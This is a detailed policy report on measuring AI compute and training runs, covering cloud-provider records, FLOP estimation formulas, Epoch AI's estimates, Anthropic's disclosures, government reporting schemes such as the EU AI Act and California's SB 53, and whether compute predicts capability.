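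Press reports of compute spending have been close to the actual figure in at least one case. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic's compute bill would be about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) later reported an actual bill of $8.9 billion for the two quarters.

### What cloud companies can see

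The cloud companies that bill OpenAI and Anthropic already know most of this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies could learn about their customers from information they mostly already have.

Cloud providers know who pays for rented compute. They also know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the number of operations the customer runs.

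Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could probably also develop ways to tell roughly what kind of work a customer is doing, using basic technical data about the hardware. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from a chatbot's users rises and falls during the day. But a cloud company can't tell what data a customer is training on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

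Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies should keep such records, check who their customers are and report the largest users to the government. They compared this to banks' duty to identify customers and keep records to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already called for rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to domestic customers with very large workloads. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

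A cloud company's records would give a government far better evidence than satellite images or leaked memos, because they would be more current and would connect a workload to a named customer. But these records are most useful when the cloud company and the developer are separate businesses. Google supplies compute to DeepMind, Meta to its own lab and SpaceX to SpaceXAI, so the company keeping the records has the same interests as the developer. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to compute that a company provides to itself, but a regulator would have more reason to audit those records.

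### Where attribution fails

Resellers hide the user even from the company that runs the machines. CoreWeave's largest customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of its revenue in 2025. Microsoft rents out some of the capacity it gets from other companies to its own customers, so even if CoreWeave's accounts correctly identified the buyer, only Microsoft would know who was using the chips.

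SpaceX's deals create a similar problem. In mid-2026 its two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which left SpaceXAI with at most 1.1 million. An observer who attributed both sites entirely to SpaceXAI would have overestimated its compute there by at least a quarter. Google has since become a tenant too. It could give the chips to DeepMind, use them for its own products or rent them to a cloud customer, possibly Anthropic, which already rents from Google.

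Company accounts often combine businesses that a government would want to separate. SpaceX's AI segment includes the social network X, so its reported AI spending covers running X as well as training models. SpaceX also bought the coding company Cursor in 2026, and Epoch AI expects to count the compute of Cursor and SpaceX's AI team together because they develop models jointly.

For export policy, the most serious gap in ownership data is compute rented by foreign companies. A dataset of owners counts machines that Chinese companies rent abroad as American, Malaysian or Singaporean. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but this figure excludes smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100 equivalents abroad, which would roughly double the amount of compute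 in Epoch AI's figure.

Customer identification would help only where sellers have to do it and they check who is behind the customer named on the contract. A Chinese developer could rent through a foreign subsidiary or an intermediary like Megaspeed, and the seller's records might then contain only the intermediary's name. A developer could also split its work among several sellers so that none saw a workload large enough to report. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country could push customers to countries with weaker ones, so they consider international adoption essential.

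### Research or customers

Two developers with the same number of chips may split them very differently between research, training and inference. Research and training compute matters more to a government that wants warning of new capabilities, while inference compute is a better guide to how many people or AI agents a developer can serve.

OpenAI spent around $8 billion, half of its 2025 compute budget, on research and development, which Epoch AI equates to roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development that year and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60 to 40.

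Anthropic and OpenAI were probably closer in research compute than their totals suggest. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 68% of OpenAI's total compute. If spending is a fair guide to how each company divided its chips, Anthropic had about 720,000 H100e for research and development, or about 80% of OpenAI's figure. Spending is an imperfect guide, because a company may use cheaper chips for one purpose than for the other.

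Anthropic has since moved further towards research. Downing reports that most of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. But these splits can change. A developer that controls its own capacity could shift chips from customers to a training run if it accepted slower service or lost sales, and outsiders might not find out until the next set of accounts.

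In September 2026 Anthropic gave more detail on compute use than financial accounts do. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish three things, including how they allocate compute. The company also reported that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and AI-led research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

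These figures cover one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. They are also shares of research compute, so an outsider needs a separate estimate of the total to convert them into a number of chips. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would make them more credible.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). He thinks audited reports are necessary for almost any agreement to slow AI development, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on machines that nobody was monitoring. Auditors could use independent estimates of each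 developer's total compute to look for compute missing from its report.

Companies would also have to agree on what the categories mean. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that a company could relabel work to keep it out of a restricted category. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest rule they consider, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, would be almost impossible to evade but would give companies no credit for moving compute to safety.

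## Estimating the size of training runs

Outsiders estimate the total compute used to train a model, measured in FLOP, separately because even an audited breakdown of a developer's compute would not show it. Governments are particularly interested in this total because some laws apply only to models above a certain threshold. The two standard methods estimate it either from the model and its training text or from the machines used to train it.

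### The two formulas

For a language model, the first method takes one line:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes twice as many, for a total of six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

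6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The rule is approximate. Epoch AI also counted the operations layer by layer for the original 2017 transformer, the design most language models still follow, and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short formula gives a higher figure, 9.5 × 10¹⁸, because about 30% of that model's parameters are in tables that turn words into numbers, which takes almost no arithmetic. These tables make up a much smaller share of today's models.

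Using the wrong parameter count causes a far bigger error. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so an analyst who used the full count would get an estimate of training compute 18 times too high.

The second method needs no information about the model:

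training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

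At 30% utilisation the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10²⁶.

The same formula can be used to estimate how many chips a training run needs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, which is under 2% of the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's total stock would have been the same whether it had one such run under way or fifty. The 32,000 chips would draw about 47 megawatts, roughly half the usual minimum for a US site in Epoch AI's data centre dataset.

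The speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second, so a developer that trained in 8-bit on the same 100,000 chips would reach 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 90 days. Epoch AI does not adjust for this, so two runs with equal totals may have used very different numbers of chips.

Epoch AI prefers the first formula when a developer has published enough detail, because the second usually involves a guess about utilisation. For the most advanced models, outsiders often lack the inputs for either.

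### Epoch AI's database of models

Epoch AI publishes a database of more than 3,700 AI models, with estimates of their training compute, number of parameters and cost. Each entry has a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means that the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" means a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of 31. The interval for a speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore runs from about 3 × 10²⁴, well below the training compute of GPT-4, to about 3 × 10²⁷.

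A single missing detail can greatly change an estimate of training compute. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training it on one chip for a week but did not state the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

The most important developers publish the least about their training runs. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and graded the precision of each estimate. The table shows the number of these models by developer.

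| Developer | High precision | Low precision | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All others | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The nine precise estimates were for models from companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Huawei, most of which had disclosed the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Epoch AI gave no number for eight of the ten speculative entries. The problem was getting worse, since GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had rough estimates but their successors, o3 and Claude Opus 4, were listed as speculative.

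When neither formula can be used, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. It takes models whose training compute it knows, fits a curve of score against compute for each test, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across the tests. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the true figure.

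Estimating compute from scores is also biased, because the curves come from older models. A newer model that gets more out of each operation will seem to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI did not use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also avoids the method for reasoning models, whose scores partly reflect extra computing at the time of use. Anyone testing whether compute predicts scores has to leave out entries estimated this way, because Epoch AI derived their compute from the scores.

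Outsiders disagree about how big some models are. In the comments on *my picture of the present in ai*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter estimated that GPT-5 has 300 to 900 billion total parameters, and another estimated around 2 trillion.

By July 2026 the public record showed signs of having fallen behind. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. Yet the largest training run it knew of was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend had continued, the largest run should have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either developers had done much larger runs that outsiders couldn't measure, or runs were no longer growing so fast.

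### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Developers seldom tell outsiders how accurate outside estimates of their training runs are. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, did so on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

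Anthropic had made a correction in the same direction before. According to a blog post by Willison (2025), the company contacted a writer to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

Kaplan knows Anthropic's training runs better than anyone outside the company, so this is much better evidence than any outside estimate. But it is an upper limit for most models, without identifying which ones, so it can't be used to check the estimate for a particular model.

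The largest outside estimates were for Mythos, which Anthropic first previewed in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. It notes that this is about what Epoch AI's long-run trend would predict. A commenter on *my picture of the present in ai* worked out a similar figure with the second formula. They supposed that Anthropic had devoted 300 megawatts to the run, enough for about 200,000 H100s, and had trained in 8-bit at 40% utilisation for three months:

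200,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 3 months ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The arithmetic is correct, but the 300 megawatts is an assumption. It is about a fifth of the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had used 23 megawatts instead, less than 2% of its power, the total would have been 10²⁶ operations. A government that knew only the size of Anthropic's fleet couldn't tell which figure was closer.

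The commenter also combined the two formulas to estimate how large a model could make good use of this much compute. If the best ratio is about 120 training tokens per active parameter, the first formula becomes 720 × parameters², so 10²⁷ FLOP corresponds to 1.2 trillion active parameters and 10²⁶ FLOP to about 370 billion. This helps check whether an estimate is plausible, though the ratio is a guess.

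Kaplan's statement doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate for Mythos. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, had said the statement covered "Most of the Claude models we released this year". In a discussion of this started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, who often publishes such estimates, replied that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, could still be above 10²⁶, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too. Nesov thinks some earlier Opus models were below that level.

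"Most" also depends on how one counts. Anthropic releases models of several sizes, and any majority of them includes small ones. Releases can also share a training run. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* suggests that Opus 4.0 to 4.8 all came from a single pretraining run. If so, one run of moderate size accounts for several of the models in Kaplan's majority. A government would probably care most about the largest run, whose size can't be determined from the statement.

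It did lead Nesov to lower several estimates. Nesov had previously guessed that the first Opus 4 model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using 8-bit arithmetic on about 50,000 H100s. The new guess is about 25,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, that comes to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the old figure. The smaller cluster accounts for a factor of two, and the change from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic accounts for another factor of two. Nesov also lowered the forecast for Anthropic's next large run from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

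A fourfold error is well inside Epoch AI's interval for a speculative estimate, so Kaplan's statement is no reason to think those intervals are too narrow. The direction of the error is more worrying, because if public estimates are usually too high, averaging many of them won't remove the bias, and a trend line drawn through them may be too steep. Both fallback methods could produce this bias. Estimates based on test scores overstate the compute used to train efficient models, and estimates based on a developer's stock of chips depend on how many the analyst assumes were used in one run.

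backslashN worried about what low totals would mean for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since a developer might need only a small one. Nesov's answer was that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the training methods developed since then are three times as efficient. A developer with those methods would still need 10²⁶ to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

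### What to count

Some disagreements about the size of a training run are about what to include in the total. Epoch AI discussed this in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in 2025 with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Epoch AI adds up the operations used in pretraining and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, and counts them all equally. It leaves out supporting work such as generating training data.

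This mattered little when pretraining made up 90 to 99% of the total, but reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability with little compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o using less than 10% more compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 thinks for longer before answering. Estimates of training compute are usually off by more than 10%, so an outsider comparing estimates for the two models would see no difference.

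Reinforcement learning also accounts for a growing share of training compute. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and in 2025 Epoch AI thought reinforcement learning could soon make up most of the training compute of frontier models.

The first formula underestimates the computation in this stage because it leaves out the operations the model uses to generate its own training text. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six more. If the model generates ten attempts at a task and trains on only one, each token it trains on requires 26 operations per parameter, and the formula gives less than a quarter of the total. The second formula still works, but generating text usually uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does, so the analyst needs a lower utilisation figure.

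Epoch AI's documentation puts the compute for "finetuning" in a separate column, and identifies finetuning partly by whether the developer calls it that. Two developers could therefore do the same work after pretraining and end up with different totals because they described it differently. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the 10²⁶ limit in Anthropic's statement includes reinforcement learning.

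Teacher models cause a larger discrepancy. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a bigger "teacher" model, which gives it abilities that would otherwise take much more training. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. Including BERT's training compute would make DistilBERT's total more than thirty times as large.

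Neither way of counting is satisfactory. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 10²⁷ FLOP and then three students with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. If the students' totals exclude the teacher's compute, three of the four models fall below 10²⁶ FLOP, although none of the three could exist without the larger run. If each student's total includes it, the four totals add up to more than 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly four times what the developer used. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the model behind Mythos. If so, whether it is above or below 10²⁶ FLOP could depend on whether the teacher's compute is counted.

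The usual totals leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Epoch AI gives a figure for only one case, Microsoft's phi-4, which used an unusually large amount of synthetic data. Generating it took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, which is small compared with the other errors in these estimates. The share may be larger now that models also write entire practice tasks, including the tools and marking schemes, as they did for the Chinese model Kimi K2. These totals also omit the separate reward models that developers train to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

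No model's total includes the computation used for discarded experiments. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents for research and development. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, these could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations. A final training run of 10²⁶ operations would use less than 4% of that capacity.

Company accounts provide one way to estimate how much developers spend on computing other than final training runs. Epoch AI has compared research spending with the cost of final training runs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It matches each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. The match is necessarily loose, because an experiment that fails this year may still influence a model several releases later.

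## What governments collect themselves

Outsiders have to infer the size of a training run from company accounts, test scores or guesses about chips, but a government can require the developer to report it. Between 2023 and 2025, the US government, the EU and California each drew up reporting requirements that depend on the number of operations used in training. In 2026 the US added two voluntary schemes that don't depend on that number.

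| Scheme | Trigger | When officials hear | Who sees the information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule under Executive Order 14110 | Training run above 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Quarterly, with plans for the next six months | Commerce Department | Never finalised, and the order behind it is gone |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | EU AI Office | In force since August 2025 |
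| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Mostly at release, with regular summaries of risk | Partly the public, partly a state agency | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | The developer's own choice | Up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Signature, by six companies | No reporting date | The companies' boards | Voluntary |

### The US rule that never took effect

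Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal.

Under the proposal, a company would have had to notify BIS if it planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquired a cluster with fast connections between machines and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 100,000 H100s, which could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation. A developer that spread the same run over 90 days could use a cluster below the threshold. The proposal did not specify whether to count 8-bit or 16-bit operations,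 so a cluster of 50,000 H100s might also have qualified.

The notices would have given officials developers' plans, which no public tracker has. A notice due on 15 April had to cover everything planned up to 15 October, so BIS would have heard about a run planned for early October almost six months before it began. It would have heard about a run planned for late October three months ahead, in the July notice. If training took three months, BIS would have had six to nine months' warning of the finished model, compared with three months if developers reported runs only when they started. Late decisions would have shortened the warning, because a developer that decided in May to start a run in June could have waited until July to report it.

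After each notice, BIS would have sent the company questions about the security of the training process, who held the finished model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the results of safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer. The executive order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of each large cluster, which Epoch AI has to work out for itself.

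BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that few if any models then in use had needed 10²⁶ operations. The first notices would therefore have been mainly about plans and clusters. The rule covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the US, so it would have produced no information on a developer in China. The public would have learned very little, because the Defense Production Act, which BIS relied on, forbids publishing such answers unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

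The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and then told officials to review everything done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The only reports known to have reached BIS are the answers to the 2024 survey, which are now nearly three years old.

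### Europe and California

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. Developers usually know early because they allocate compute before training, so the AI Office could hear of a three-month run more than two months before it ends.

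These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. They concern models that a company puts on the EU market, so they may never cover a model that an American developer uses only in-house.

A notification shows only that a model is above the threshold. But developers must also keep technical documents that state the training compute, training time and energy used, and give them to the AI Office on request. An EU official could therefore find out the actual training compute of a model like Mythos, for which plausible outside estimates differ by a factor of ten.

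The public has no such right. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, though it may protect trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list, and no developer's notification appears to be public. Even a bare list of names would help outside trackers identify models that had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, though they couldn't be certain because the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

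California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't require them to disclose the amount. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could be valuable because they cover in-house models. The law provides only a hint about compute, because a company required to publish a framework has at least begun a run above 10²⁶ operations, but a company might also publish one by choice.

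### The voluntary US schemes

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), in June 2026. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", and may then give officials access for up to 30 days before release (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Outsiders know little about what the government learns this way. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked the President to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

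The White House accord that six companies signed that same month doesn't provide for compute reporting either. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since accepted five deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027, none of which concerns compute (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor might well see a developer's compute records, but under the accord auditors report to the company's board.

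US officials can now test models, which gives them better evidence of what a model can do than the BIS rule would have. But they get this evidence much later, and only if the developer agrees.

### Records kept for other purposes

Export licence applications also give governments indirect evidence about computing power. An exporter that applies for a US licence to sell advanced chips has to name the end user and state the quantity and value. US law keeps individual applications confidential, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knows much more about intended sales than the public does. But a licensed sale may never take place, and many sales to allied countries need no licence.

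Requests for grid connections can give the earliest warning. A company that wants hundreds of megawatts usually has to ask the local utility or grid operator before it clears any land. But it may ask several utilities about the same project, so the total capacity requested can greatly exceed what companies build.

The EU also requires data centre operators to report their energy and water use, as the World Bank's *Compute* mentions. The requirement applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for about 340 H100s. Epoch AI's dataset usually covers only data centres of around 100 megawatts or more, 200 times that threshold. European officials have figures for many sites that are too small for satellite analysts to look for, and the reports include IT power, which those analysts have to estimate by counting cooling fans. The reports don't distinguish AI chips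 from ordinary servers, and the public sees only aggregated figures.

Customs records are the most detailed official statistics, but two governments can record the same trade differently. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, uses three customs categories to track AI hardware. The totals below are sums of the monthly figures in the note's *Accessible Data*.

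| Goods shipped from Taiwan to the US, January to July 2025 | US import records | Taiwanese export records |
|---|---|---|
| Processing units, such as complete servers | $27.6 billion | $19.1 billion |
| Other units, such as server baseboards | $8.8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| Parts, such as graphics cards | $23.0 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Total | $59.4 billion | $61.5 billion |

The US and Taiwanese totals are within 4% of each other, but Taiwan recorded almost four times as much trade in the second category. The two countries seem to classify the same goods differently, so analysts should combine the three categories. They should also combine several months of data, because the totals for February 2025 alone differ by 39%. Even for the whole of 2024, Taiwan's total was 15% higher.

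A narrower category doesn't solve the problem. The US has a code specifically for graphics processors, but de Soyres and colleagues found that imports under it were far below what Nvidia's production would suggest, probably because most of the chips arrive inside servers. Outsiders mostly work with the published totals, but customs officers have the declaration for each shipment, with the importer's name and a description of the goods. They could search those declarations for particular chip models.

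### Official bodies that use public data

The same Federal Reserve note relied on Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI supercomputers, published by Epoch AI, to compare countries' computing capacity. The dataset misses most of the world's capacity. In July 2025 the US had 69% of the capacity it recorded, and China had 18%.

China's recorded capacity grew by only 3% between December 2024 and July 2025. But the note's customs data show that China and Hong Kong imported $71 billion of goods in the three customs categories in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Some of those goods had nothing to do with AI, and Hong Kong may have re-exported others. Even so, it seems more likely that researchers had stopped finding new Chinese systems than that China had almost stopped adding them.

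The World Bank found that data on who owns AI chips are scarce, partly because companies keep the data secret and partly because countries have no common standard for reporting them. It instead used TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, and commercial data on co-location data centres, where companies rent space for their machines.

In June 2025, high-income countries had 97% of the computing capacity in the TOP500 ranking, and middle-income countries other than China and India had 1%. That leaves about 2% for China and India together, whereas Epoch AI's trade-based estimate gives China alone about 10% of AI compute. Owners choose whether to enter their machines, and Chinese owners have largely stopped doing so. TOP500 also ranks machines by their speed at high-precision scientific arithmetic, which matters little for AI. These figures support the World Bank's main point, that poor countries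 have hardly any computing power, but they are no use for comparing the US with China.

### How many models cross the thresholds

A notification is most informative when few models trigger one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed each threshold. It assumes that the compute used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 40% of it will go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. It then divides the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations, with the 90% interval in brackets.

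| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The medians imply about 32 new models above the EU's threshold in 2026 and 48, or nearly one a week, in 2028. Kumar and Manning also expect about 15 models a year to use at least a tenth as much computing power as the largest training run. That would be about half of the new models above the EU's threshold in 2026, but less than a third in 2028.

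The forecast fitted the data well at first. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, almost exactly halfway between the medians for the ends of 2024 and 2025. Kumar and Manning's own test is less convincing, because they checked the model against counts from 2020 to 2023 after fitting it to data that included those years. Their 40% share of compute for training also looks high, since OpenAI's final training runs probably got less than a quarter of its compute. If the true share is lower, fewer models will cross the thresholds than they forecast. But their data include only notable models, which makes the forecast too low.

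The number of models the AI Office hears about will also differ from the forecast, because some Chinese models won't be available in the EU, while a company that modifies someone else's model may itself have to notify the AI Office.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations limits how many models are covered but can miss the most important ones. According to Kaplan, some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with less computing power than that. Officials relying on this threshold would not be notified of those training runs, but they would be notified of a larger run by a less efficient developer that produced a weaker model. The EU's threshold probably covers Anthropic's models, but officials would have to pick them out from dozens of others.

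Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run, such as one covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. This threshold would keep covering about 14 to 16 new models a year. But a regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which outsiders can't measure well. If that run used 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁵, but if it used 10²⁷, the threshold would be 10²⁶ and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it.

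## How well compute predicts capability

These laws set thresholds on the assumption that training compute indicates what a model can do. Testing that assumption requires a measure of capability that works for both weak and strong models. No single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) provides one. GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while newer models get nearly everything right on older tests.

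### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which Epoch AI developed with researchers at Google DeepMind. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model whose capability is half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%.

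Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This gives GPT-4 a value of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The published ECI uses the same method with newer data and a scale with larger numbers, on which Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.

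The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so any link between capability and compute is not built in. The capability scores also agree fairly well with a separate measure, the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons.

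A single number for overall capability doesn't show what a model is especially good or bad at. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that involves images. A government worried about cyberattacks would still need to test directly how well a model can carry them out.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues then used their scale to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress. They related capability to training compute F:

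C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute when the algorithms stay the same, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with ln F lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, which means about a sixth of the compute needed a year earlier.

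Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. If algorithms contributed 0.30 of that, compute contributed the other 0.25, which corresponds to training compute growing 4.5-fold a year. This is consistent with Epoch AI's direct estimate of about fivefold.

The sixfold figure is still very uncertain, because it depends on k, and all the evidence for k comes from twelve models made by one company. The compute requirement falls 4-fold a year if k is estimated from Llama 2, and 20-fold if it is estimated from Llama 3.1. With the statistical error in both estimates included, the range is from no fall to 50-fold.

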